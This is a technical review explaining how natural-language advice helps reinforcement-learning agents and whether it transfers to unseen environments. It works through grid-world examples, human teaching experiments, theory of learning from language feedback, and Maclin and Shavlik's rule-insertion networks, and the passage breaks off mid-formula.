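# Natural-language advice for reinforcement-learning agents and its transfer to unseen environments

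## Reinforcement learning and the kinds of help a person can give

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and collecting numerical rewards. The agent isn't shown the right moves, so it tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of how much reward they bring, and over many attempts comes to prefer those that have brought the most. The idea of helping a program by telling it something is older than most of the methods now in use. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace it to John McCarthy's 1959 design for an "Advice Taker". From the 1990s, researchers gave advice to reinforcement learners, at first as formal rules and later in ordinary English. They hoped that advice would save the agent time and that a sentence such as "keep away from the water" would still be useful in a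 place where the agent had never been.

### A room, a door and a ball

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a room five squares wide and five deep. A blue door stands in the top right corner, and a red ball lies on the middle square. The agent can move up, down, left or right by one square, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the door earns 1 point and ends the attempt, called an episode. Touching the ball loses 1 point. Nothing else affects the score. The room is a simplified version of BabyAI, a research platform that Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues introduced in *BabyAI* (2018). In BabyAI, the grid holds coloured balls, boxes, doors and keys, and the agent sees only the patch in front of it, along with a short written instruction.

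The state is what the agent needs to know about its current situation to predict what its actions will do. In this room, the state is the agent's own square, since nothing else moves. An action is one of the four moves, and a reward is the number the agent receives after a move. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. For example, "on the bottom row, go right" could be part of a policy. Textbooks call this setup a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, a transition function that gives the chance of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

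Many methods work through Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s. With γ at 0.9, the move that reaches the door is worth 1, the move before it 0.9, and the first move of the best eight-move route about 0.48. The agent has none of these figures at the start. It begins with zeros, and the algorithm called Q-learning corrects them after every move:

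Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate. If α is 0.5, the value of the agent's last move rises from 0 to 0.5 when it first reaches the door, but the door does not yet affect the value of any earlier move. The second time the agent arrives by the same route, the value of the second-to-last move rises to 0.225. The door's effect moves back one square with each success, so it does not reach the value of the first move until the eighth success.

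All of this assumes that the agent finds the door. Until it does, it has to explore by taking actions whose value it does not know. One common method takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where a higher "temperature" τ makes the choice more random. Under either method, an agent that has learned nothing moves at random. It reaches the door in eight moves about once in 936 attempts, and 36 of the 70 possible eight-move routes run over the ball. In a room ten squares by ten, the shortest route takes 18 moves, and the chance of finding one that short is about one in 1.4 million. An agent allowed more moves will do better, but learning time still grows with the size of the environment. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*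 (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) gives this growth as a main reason for bringing in information from outside.

The reward also carries little information when it does arrive. BabyAI gives no reward until the agent completes the task, and then gives 1 − 0.9·N/H, where N is the number of steps used and H the limit, according to *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An agent that finishes in a quarter of the allowed steps gets 0.775. An agent that runs out of time one step from the door gets 0, the same as one that spent the episode bumping into a wall. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019), methods of that time needed millions or billions of interactions. Training language models by reinforcement has a similar problem. *Expanding the Capabilities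 of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training often yields one bit per attempt, right or wrong, which holds almost no information about what went wrong or how to fix it.

### What counts as advice

Bignold and colleagues distinguish what an agent learns by interacting with its environment from external information, which comes from other sources. If a person eats some berries and falls ill, they have learned from the environment, whereas a friend's warning not to eat the berries is external information. Advice is one of several kinds of external information.

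Here, advice means a statement from a teacher about what to do, avoid or expect, which the learner may use or overrule. The term is broader in the literature. Najar and Chetouani found it applied to rules, constraints, critiques and occasionally demonstrations, and their own definition covers any teaching signal that the teacher can give without carrying out the task. That definition would count a bare "good" or "wrong" as advice. This report excludes such verdicts because comparing advice with critique would mean little if advice included critique.

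| Kind of help | In the grid game | What the teacher must know | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | "Keep to the edge of the room" | Something true and useful about the task, in terms that match what the agent can sense and do | A statement to interpret, try out and perhaps drop |
| Demonstration | The teacher steers the agent to the door | How to perform the task with the agent's own controls | A sequence of states and actions |
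| Critique | "Bad", after a step towards the ball | Whether the move just made was a good one | A plus or minus on that move |
| Reward | 1 point at the door | How to score every outcome in numbers | A number, often late, with no reason attached |
| Goal instruction | "Open the green door", in a room with several doors | Which outcome someone wants | The condition on which reward will depend |
| Explanation | "It went round by the wall because the ball costs a point" | Why the behaviour suits the task | A link between situation, behaviour and the structure of the task |

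Demonstration requires the most skill and attention from the teacher and leaves the learner the least freedom. A teacher with a joystick decides what the robot does, whereas a robot given spoken advice still controls its own actions. Najar and Chetouani note that people can give spoken advice even if they could not perform the task themselves, and that they can give it in fragments. Speech works poorly for fast-moving tasks because the moment to act may have passed by the time someone finishes the sentence.

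To give critique, a teacher only needs to recognise a good move on seeing it, but the agent has to make the move first. If the agent steps left and is told "bad", it still has to find out which of the three other moves is right. "No, up" is more useful because it names the right move. Researchers call this corrective feedback, and under the definition above it is advice given after the move rather than before.

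Critique and reward can both take the form of plus or minus one, but a critique applies to one action, while a reward scores what happened and leaves the agent to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. Some systems therefore treat critique as evidence about the policy. Policy shaping, for example, multiplies the agent's own action probabilities by those suggested by the teacher's input. A person can also help by adding rewards. Bignold and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle whose designers gave it extra reward for riding towards its goal, because the task itself gave a reward only on arrival.

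Advice and explanation are harder to tell apart. "Red balls cost a point" is advice about what to expect, but it becomes an explanation when the speaker ties it to something the agent did or ought to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts human input by intent: evaluating, instructing, describing, or not intending to teach at all. Under this scheme, "go up" and a general rule belong to different categories. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), any declarative statement about the environment can count as "descriptive feedback". Because these schemes differ, a result about "language feedback" under one may concern something quite different under another.

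Advice also requires work that a plus or minus does not. Somebody has to connect its words to states, actions or rewards, which researchers call grounding. Many systems skip this step. Bignold and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent can already map "left" to the corresponding action. Because a teacher can be wrong, the learner also needs a way to change or discard advice based on later reward, which is called refinement.

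### Hard cases

"Go left now" is the most local kind of advice. The speaker doesn't say when going left is right, so the learner must infer the condition from its current state. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call an instruction a partial policy because it fixes the action in some states and leaves the rest open. The learner still has to work out which states the instruction covers. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), Krening has the agent keep going left for a set number of steps, equal to the seconds a piece of advice should last times the steps the game runs per second, so three seconds at two steps a second gives six steps. The agent stores "left" for each state it passes through and repeats it whenever it returns to that state. Newer advice from the person can replace the stored move, but poor reward can't. This makes the instruction closer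 to an order than it would be for a learner that weighs advice against its own Q-values.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) treats sentences like "Never touch red objects" as constraints. This sentence applies in every state but doesn't explain how to reach the door. The agent maximises reward while trying to hold the expected cost of violations below a threshold, which also comes from the text, as when a sentence allows five steps on lava. The paper distinguishes constraints from negative rewards, partly because a large penalty can produce an agent that won't move. A sentence is part of the task if it binds the agent whatever the agent later learns, but the same sentence is advice if the agent may start touching red objects after finding that they are harmless. This difference matters to someone who wants a robot to stay away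 from a hot stove, because the wording alone doesn't show whether the designer built the robot to treat it as a constraint or as advice.

"Open the blue door" can be advice or a goal instruction. In the room above, where the blue door always gives a reward, it is advice, because the agent would have discovered the same fact in time. In BabyAI, the reward depends on the instruction, so an agent without the sentence cannot tell which door counts. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) lists the parts of BabyAI's instructions, which combine phrases such as "go to" and "pick up" with objects in six colours. Luketina and colleagues call the BabyAI arrangement language-conditional, and use "language-assisted" for text that helps with a task the agent could learn without it. An agent also has no reason to overrule a goal instruction, since opening the green door instead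 would mean failing the task.

A player's remark is the hardest kind of help to classify. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) gives the example "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me", from someone who has just moved up. The player describes an action and recommends nothing. But the system also records the situation and the move, and a model trained on many such records can connect the words with both. When the agent later meets an obstacle at its side, the model can turn the old remark into a suggestion to move up. The recorded move is a demonstration, the remark is a description, and the learner receives advice. Turning the remark into advice assumes that the player was good at the game, which the remark does not state. The remark is also partly an explanation, because "dodging" gives the purpose of the move,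 while "moving up" would not.

### What "unseen" can mean

Claims that advice helps in "unseen environments" are hard to compare because the phrase covers very different tests. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of environments, each specified by a setting called the context. The agent trains on some contexts and is tested on others, which may differ in their starting state, transition function, reward function or appearance. These differences give four senses of "unseen", and there is also an older, fifth sense.

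- A new state in a known environment. The room is the same, but the agent has never stood on the square to the right of the ball. Earlier research usually meant this by generalisation.
- A new layout with the same rules. The door has moved to the bottom right and a wall crosses the room. Procgen, a suite of generated video games, trains agents on 200 levels of a game and tests them on its full range of levels.
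- New rules. The floor is now ice, and every move carries the agent two squares, though the door still pays 1. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses changes of this kind, in gravity or friction, with the reward held fixed.
- A new task. The room and the moves are the same, but the door now pays nothing and the ball is worth a point. Yang and colleagues do this with a key that earns 3 points in training and costs 3 in the test. The agent usually needs some sign that the goal has changed, since one policy cannot serve both.
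- A new domain. The agent leaves the grid for a kitchen, or a simulator for a physical robot, and meets different objects and different sensor readings. Kirk and colleagues hold the set of actions fixed, so a game with other controls falls outside even their scheme.

Each of these comes in degrees. An agent that trained in rooms five to ten squares on a side will do better in a room of seven than in one of thirty. It may also encounter familiar parts in a new combination.

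Tests also differ in whether the agent can train in the new environment. A zero-shot test allows no training there, while other tests let the agent keep learning and measure how quickly it improves. Advice that works well in one kind of test might work poorly in the other. Some studies report the generalisation gap, the average return in training minus the average return in the test, but an agent that moves at random in both can have a gap of zero.

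The wording of an instruction and the environment can each change without the other. Luketina and colleagues give the example of a system that is trained on only one of the requests "fetch a stick" and "grab a stick and come back" and may not recognise the other as the same request. Yang and colleagues change both wording and environment in their grid-world test. They train the agent on 787 written constraints, then test it on another 197 with new maps and the new value for the key. A low score on such a test could come from the new wording, the new maps or the new key value.

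## Why advice might carry further than examples

In an unseen environment, an agent meets states where it has no experience of its own and no recorded behaviour to copy. The argument that advice should still help there has four premises:

1. Advice names a condition, so it applies in every state that meets the condition, whether or not anyone has visited that state.
2. The learner can recover the condition from the words.
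3. The features that the advice names still matter in the new setting.
4. The learner can drop advice that fails.

### One rule and 256 patterns

Suppose an agent on a grid can see the eight cells around it, each either free or blocked. (Harrison and colleagues gave their agent this kind of three-by-three view in the arcade game Frogger.) The agent could see 2⁸ = 256 patterns. The rule "if the cell above is blocked, do not go up" depends on only one cell, so it covers 2⁷ = 128 of them. A narrower rule, such as "if the cell above is blocked and the cell on the left is free, go left", covers 64.

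Suppose the agent watches a teacher make one move. If the agent matches whole patterns, that move covers one pattern, and a pattern that differs only in a corner cell counts as new. If the 128 patterns with the cell above blocked turn up at random and equally often, the agent has to watch about 695 moves on average to see them all. Each move gives more detail about its own pattern than the rule against moving up into a blocked cell, because the move shows a good action, while the rule only excludes one action out of four. But a teacher who goes left under a blocked cell hasn't shown that going up would fail.

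The gap is much smaller for a learner that generalises over features. Suppose it treats the eight cells separately and assumes that going up is a mistake only when one particular cell is blocked. This gives it eight candidate rules, one for each cell. Whenever the teacher goes up, the learner can discard every rule that names a cell blocked at the time. A wrong rule survives a random pattern half the time, so after seven upward moves there is only about a 5% chance that any wrong rule is left. Once only the right rule remains, the learner can apply it to all 128 patterns, most of which it has never seen. A teacher could also eliminate all seven wrong rules in one move by going up from a cell whose other seven neighbours are all blocked.

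These small numbers depend on the assumption that a single cell determines the answer. A learner that considers every possible yes-or-no rule over the 256 patterns has 2²⁵⁶ candidates and must learn each pattern separately. Advice therefore helps most when the learner does not know which features matter, or when the rule combines several of them.

People also generalise over features, and one general statement seems to shift their expectations about as much as several examples. In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum (2020) told adults about invented kinds of bird, flower and object on a distant planet. Some read a general statement such as "Feps have white wings", while others saw one to four examples, which a scientist either showed them on purpose or came across by accident. Everyone then estimated the chance that the next fep would have white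 wings. The statement produced a stronger expectation than one deliberate example and about the same as three or four. Accidental examples never clearly matched it. The statement together with one example produced a stronger expectation than the statement alone.

### Where the premises can fail

Advice can only include conditions that the teacher can put into words. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) point out in *Show or tell?* that teaching by demonstration is still widespread in music, dance, sport and medical procedures, even though these fields have large vocabularies. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) found in *Language and Experience* that written advice helped least in video games that mainly required motor skill. Local advice such as "go left now" names no condition, so it may cover no more states than an observed move does.

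Even when the teacher states a condition, the learner may not recover it, because general statements are vague about exceptions. As Tessler and colleagues note, "Swans are white" is compatible with some black swans, and people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although the vast majority don't. The learner also has to act on what it has understood. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, verbal instructions alone did not stop people from crediting locations that did not affect the outcome.

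Language models can also have trouble using advice. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models several rounds of comments on their wrong answers to hard problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The comments came from a model that had the correct solution or test results, but the models receiving them made only limited use of them. After training on such exchanges about mathematics, models also made better use of comments on code, puzzles and mazes. A model can therefore get better at using advice even if the advice itself doesn't improve.

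Whether the premise about features holds depends on what has changed. The rule about blocked cells holds in a new maze with solid walls, but it fails if the agent can push the blocks. "Stay away from the red ball" becomes bad advice once the ball is worth a point. In such cases a rule's breadth is a disadvantage, because a mistaken rule misleads the agent in 128 patterns, while a mistaken example misleads it in one. Advice is best suited to changes that don't alter the features it names or their effects, such as a new layout in the same game.

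Dropping bad advice is hard because an agent that obeys a false warning never gets the experience that would refute it. In a study by Colas and colleagues, players read messages from earlier players, and 11% of those messages contained errors. In one game, a person and a computer model were each warned about green blocks that were actually harmless. Neither touched the blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. An agent that occasionally acts at random will eventually test a false warning, but it will also sometimes test true ones.

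Psychologists have found mixed results on how well people recover from wrong instructions. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that accurate advice can significantly improve people's learning from reward, but that inaccurate instruction is often harmful, possibly because confirmation bias leads people to give less weight to outcomes that contradict what they were told. But participants in *Consider the Source* (2015) followed bad advice at first and then realised from experience that it was not helping, and the study found no overall bias towards the instructions. The task was more complicated than usual, which may have weakened the instructions' effect.

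### Telling and showing between people

The most direct comparison of advice with demonstration comes from experiments with pairs of people. In the 2023 study by Sumers and colleagues, a learner steered a figure around a screen for eight seconds, collecting objects worth plus or minus one point. The objects varied in colour, shape and fill, which made eight types. Both the learner and the teacher saw these features, but only the teacher saw the values. After each round, the teacher could either send chat messages or replay the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, each on a new map with the same rule, the learner had to give the value of all eight types.

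The first experiment tested 416 people in 208 pairs, with rules at three levels of complexity. The simplest rule depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". The medium rule combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest required all three. Learners knew less at the end when the rule was more complex, and the drop was larger for those taught by demonstration than for those taught in words. The demonstration group also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though this effect was weak (p = 0.045). For example, a learner who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles, and only triangles, were good.

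To find out why words did better, the researchers ran a second experiment with 568 people in 284 pairs, using only the two easier levels. Half the teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. They could still write "top left the top 2 are negative", but this helped little on the next map. Without those details, teaching in words worked much less well, and even with the simplest rule these pairs scored lower than the demonstration pairs. Demonstration was largely unaffected, because most teachers just played as well as they could. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the level.

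The advantage of language in the first experiment therefore depended on the teacher knowing which features the learner could see. An earlier experiment in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had already suggested this. It used a similar game with objects worth between −10 and 10 points, played by 164 pairs and by 111 people alone. The best possible final score was 186.

| Condition | Average final score |
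|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Chat, teacher does not see them | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher does not see them | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, player sees the values directly | 168 |

Learners who chatted with a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours did no better than learners with no teacher. When the teacher and learner could both see them, chat and demonstration led to similar scores but taught different things. Learners who watched demonstrations came to favour circles in general. Only those who chatted with a teacher who had the full view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. A similar mismatch can arise between people and robots, because a robot's sensors may not register what a person would mention. For example, a robot that cannot detect shine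 would struggle to use the advice "keep off the shiny floor".

People in these experiments already shared English words for pink and triangle, so the results might reflect that vocabulary more than any general advantage of language. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed the shared vocabulary by training neural networks to teach each other from scratch. In each game, every colour and shape had a value, and the student had to choose the best of three objects. The teacher knew the values and could send either up to ten symbols, from a vocabulary of 80 that had no meaning at the start, or two chosen examples, each showing three objects and the best choice among them. Yu and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the possible ways to assign the values and tested them on the rest.

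With three colours and three shapes, examples worked better than the symbols the networks had invented, because the symbols had overfitted to the assignments seen in training. With four to six of each, the symbols worked better. The number of possible examples rises from 84 with three of each to 7,140 with six, so two examples convey less of what the student needs. The symbols also worked better when the teacher had little training. When teachers had seen only 5% of the assignments, students who received examples chose no better than chance, while those who received symbols stayed well above it. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages, which must have stood for broad statements about what was good and bad.

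These simulations support the claim that a language can express general statements even without human conventions. But the teacher knew the values in each new world and sent a new message each time, so the student never had to apply an old message in a new world. The simulations tested whether the teacher could describe a new task, not whether advice about one task helps in another.

### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

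How well advice transfers also depends on its type. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues model a guide who speaks once to someone picking mushrooms. The listener picks one mushroom from a patch of three, then does the same in further patches that the guide can't see. There are nine kinds of mushroom, each with a colour and a texture. The guide can give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2".

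If the listener will make H choices in all, the value of an utterance u is

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch, and U_future is that expected reward averaged over all possible patches. When H is 1, only U_present counts. As H grows, U_future comes to dominate.

The nine kinds of mushroom make 84 possible patches of three. An instruction to pick the spotted green mushroom applies in only 28 of them, and the listener chooses at random in the rest. If green is worth 2 points, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, this instruction earns an average of 0.75 points per patch. The description "green is worth 2" helps the listener choose in almost all of the 64 patches that contain a green mushroom. It earns about 1.3 points per patch, compared with 1.75 for someone who always picks the best mushroom. A description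 can also cover something absent from the current patch, such as a poisonous mushroom the listener has yet to meet. Instructions do better when H is 1, because they can name the best mushroom in the current patch.

People chose their words in much the same way. In an experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit more. Their 2,772 utterances also helped simulated learners that then learned from reward. After 25 choices, a learner without advice had earned 12.14 points less than the best possible choices would have earned. With advice, the shortfall was between 9.42 and 10.23 points, depending on how the learner interpreted the words.

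One of these learners generalised cautiously from instructions, inferring that the speaker probably had only the present patch in mind, and generalised further from descriptions. However, the model leaves out much of what makes advice difficult in practice. In the model, the listener already knows what "spotted" refers to, and each choice is independent, with no route to plan. Each feature also keeps the same value from patch to patch, so the features named in one patch still matter in the next one.

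### When feedback in words beats reward

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study how quickly an agent can learn from comments alone. The agent receives a comment after each action but never sees its reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each specifying the reward for every action and the comments the agent would receive. After each comment, the agent discards the hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. For instance, "You missed; the ship is further left" eliminates every hypothesis that puts the ship to the right of the shot.

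The difficulty of a problem depends on how long the agent can remain uncertain about reward despite the comments it receives. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension. Given a list of actions the agent has already tried, a new action a is independent of the list, at a tolerance ε, if two hypotheses can both fit the comments on the list to within ε² and still predict rewards for a that differ by more than ε. The earlier comments then leave the reward for a uncertain. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at some tolerance of at least ε. If the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the rewards of all other actions.

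The main example is a problem with L steps and N options at each step, where the agent earns a reward only if it gets every step right. The table gives the order of growth for four kinds of feedback, and the value of each for N = 10 and L = 5, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Growth of the dimension | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct (reward) | N^L | 100,000 |
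| Position of the first wrong step | N × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

With reward alone, the agent may have to try every combination of actions. If advice tells it where its first mistake is, it can work on one step at a time. If the advice also corrects the mistake, the agent doesn't have to search for the right action at that step.

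These gains depend on three conditions. The agent must be able to work out the reward from a hypothesis and check whether a comment fits a hypothesis, and the comments must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. Under these conditions, Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm, HELiX, learns at a rate that depends on the dimension. They also prove that if comments let the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, learning from comments is no harder than learning from reward. The dimension is infinite when the comments are random text. It can also be infinite when a comment names the best action but leaves the rewards of all other actions open, even though an agent can learn from such a comment in one step. The dimension therefore gives only an upper limit on difficulty.

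The theory explains why language feedback can work better than reward, but it gives less support to the claim that it works better than examples. In the table, the agent learns fastest from the full list of correct steps, which is a written demonstration. "Transfer" in the measure's name refers to using comments to learn about reward within one fixed problem, and the agent never moves to another. The table and proofs don't cover a second problem with a different solution, where the full list of steps could be useless but a general remark about how such problems work might still help.

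### Controls for a fair test

To show that advice carries over better than examples, an experiment has to rule out several other explanations for a good result. The most important, which the 256 patterns illustrate, is a difference in how the agents learn. If the agent given sentences has a network that generalises over features, while the agent given recorded moves matches whole patterns, the first may win because of its network. The comparison agent should therefore be equally capable and receive the same behaviour without the words. Harrison and colleagues gave their comparison agent the same recorded moves in Frogger, but it used a different kind of learner, so their result does not rule out this explanation.

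An agent with advice also has an extra input, and often extra parameters to process it. Researchers can check whether these explain its improvement by giving another agent irrelevant text of the same length, or real advice paired with the wrong situations. If that agent improves just as much, the meaning of the advice was not the cause. Shuffling the words within each sentence is a weaker check, because an agent may still infer the right rule from "blocked", "above" and "up" in any order.

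A fair comparison of advice and examples also requires equal human effort. In the 2020 experiment by Sumers and colleagues, teachers could write as many messages as they liked, with no time limit, while each demonstration lasted eight seconds. Effort could be measured in time, but the total should include the hours spent writing a grammar, labelling objects or correcting sentences that the agent misread. Simulated comparisons can be unequal too. In most of the tests by Yu and colleagues, a teacher could choose among roughly 10¹⁹ sequences of ten symbols but, with four colours and four shapes, only about 157,000 pairs of examples. They report that the same pattern appeared when they changed the length of the messages and the number of examples.

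Finally, researchers should state what is new about the test setting and whether the agent can learn there before it is measured. In the 2023 experiment with people, the maps changed between rounds but the values of the objects did not. The result therefore applies to new layouts with the same rules, and it can't show whether a learner would cope if pink objects started to subtract points.

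## Advice as rules that the learner can revise

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by telling it facts. It would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and act on what it could deduce from them. In McCarthy's main example, someone at a desk wants to get to the airport and has a car at home, within walking distance. The program should deduce that the person should first walk to the car. If it chose badly, the user would add a sentence instead of changing the code. McCarthy described the program but did not build it. His design did not include learning from reward, so the program would have relied on a false sentence until somebody corrected it.

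In 1981 Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow divided advice-taking into steps. Nandivada (2000) goes through them in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture on later work. The program has to obtain the advice, convert it to an internal form, make it executable, combine it with what it already knows, and judge whether it helped. Making the advice executable is often difficult. In the card game Hearts, "avoid taking points" is sound advice, but it doesn't specify which card to play. Mostow's program could turn this advice into a procedure for choosing cards, although a person had to pick the transformation to apply at each stage.

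Reinforcement learning offered a way to judge advice, because if advice changes what an agent does, later rewards will show whether the change was an improvement. The systems below all use reward in this way, but none accepts advice in English. People wrote their advice as program code, inequalities, tables of numbers or logical formulas, and later researchers added English interfaces to such rules.

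### A rule inside a neural network

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, built an agent that takes advice while it learns. A neural network estimates its Q-values. The inputs describe what the agent senses, each output is the estimated value of one action, and "hidden units" in between combine the inputs. A person watches the agent play and can interrupt at any time with a rule in a simple programming language. One of the rules that Nandivada reproduces reads, in slightly simplified form:

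IF an enemy is near and west AND an obstacle is near and north THEN move east, move north

The agent divides its surroundings into sectors and measures how much of each sector every type of object fills. Before anyone gives advice, the designers ground words such as "near" and "west" by defining them by hand in terms of those sectors. The phrase "an enemy is near and west" then becomes a test on particular inputs.

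Next, the system compiles the condition into a new hidden unit. It uses a method called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which sets the weights so that the unit acts like a logical "and", nearly on when the whole condition holds and nearly off otherwise. Suppose each of the two tests feeds into the unit with a weight of 4, and the unit has a threshold of 6. When both tests are true, the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which the usual S-shaped function turns into an activation of 0.88. When only one is true, the total is −2 and the activation is 0.12.

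The system then links this unit to the output for moving east. The second move needs memory, because the agent should go north only after completing the first part of the plan. A second new unit switches on if the first was active a moment ago and the agent has just moved east, and this unit raises the value of moving north. Other rules can contain loops, such as pushing and moving east repeatedly until the agent is no longer surrounded. The old units stay in place, so the agent keeps what it learned before the advice.

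Suppose that, in the situation the rule describes, the network's estimates were 0.9 for moving south and 0.6 for moving east before the rule was added. If the new link has a weight of 1, it adds 0.88 to the value of moving east, raising it to 1.48, so the agent now goes east. Q-learning then adjusts the new weights like any others. If moving east is actually worth only 0.2, perhaps because a second enemy tends to wait there, the estimate is 1.28 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first correction reduces the link's weight by 0.1 × 1.28 × 0.88, or about 0.11. After eight corrections, the value of moving east falls below 0.9, even if nothing else in the network changes, and the agent goes back to moving south.

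Learning can also change a rule's condition. If moving east works well whenever an enemy is nearby to the west, with or without an obstacle to the north, the weights can shift until the unit responds only to the enemy, so the agent's rule becomes broader than the advice it was given. Refinement in this system can therefore weaken a rule, strengthen it, or change the states it covers.

Recommendations are easier to correct in this way than warnings. An agent told to move east does so and soon finds out what happens, but one told not to move east may not find out, like the player who avoided harmless green blocks.

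Maclin and Shavlik tested the system in a simple video game. According to Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review of the work, the agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid, fleeing enemies and collecting rewards among obstacles. The game places it in a new, randomly generated environment each time, and an episode ends when an enemy catches the agent or after 500 steps. The agent can move or push in four directions, or do nothing. The researchers trained agents for 1,000 episodes, inserted one of four sets of advice, and trained them for 2,000 more. The comparison agents trained for all 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

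| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised total reward, by between 30% and 52%, and the differences were statistically significant at the 99% level. The effects also match the advice. Agents with advice about eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many as agents without advice, and those told what to do when surrounded survived longest. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from the additional hidden units, which the comparison agents apparently lacked. None of the agents played very well, since even the longest-surviving group lasted about 46 of a possible 500 moves.

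Maclin and Shavlik inserted advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and Nandivada reports that the agents converged to the same level of reward in each case. A teacher can therefore wait to see what the agent gets wrong before giving advice, which is easier than writing down everything useful beforehand. The 1994 system took a single piece of advice. In their longer account, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), Maclin and Shavlik found that further advice could bring further gains, and that their method worked better than a naive technique for using advice. Comparing methods in this way helps to separate the value of a rule from the value of how the learner uses it.

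Gustafson doubted that the experiments showed a saving in training. More units mean more weights to adjust, so an agent with advice might take longer to converge. Nandivada complained that the work did not address generalisation. The agents met random layouts throughout, with and without advice, so the results show that rules helped an agent learn a game with varying layouts, but not that advice helped its skill transfer to a game unlike those it had trained on.

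Wawa, a later system from the same group at the University of Wisconsin, showed more clearly how one rule can apply to many new cases. *A System for Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract* (Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik, 2002) describes how Wawa builds agents that search the web. One of its networks scores links and learns by reinforcement, while another scores pages and learns from users' ratings. Users write rules of the form "when precondition then action" and choose a strength from "weakly" to "definitely". Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik call these instructions "advice" because the agent refines them instead of following them blindly.

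Wawa represents a page by the words on it and their positions. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, this gives about a million possible features, too many to learn from labelled examples alone. A user's rule focuses learning on the features it mentions by giving them large weights. The other features start with weights near zero but can still gain influence after a lot of training. Rules can also contain variables. For example, a user can advise the agent to show any page whose title contains "?FirstName ?LastName 's Home Page", and the agent fills in the name when it receives a request. The rule then works for people the user hadn't thought of, provided their home pages have titles of that kind.

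### Advice as a constraint with a price

Once a rule is part of a neural network, nobody can easily say how much experience it would take to overturn it. In 2005 the Wisconsin group tried a method that sets the price of ignoring advice explicitly. They adapted knowledge-based kernel regression, a technique for fitting a function to data while also respecting rules, so that it could estimate Q-values. Each action has its own function, and a rule puts a lower limit on that function wherever a condition holds:

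Bx ≤ d ⇒ Q(x) ≥ hᵀx + β

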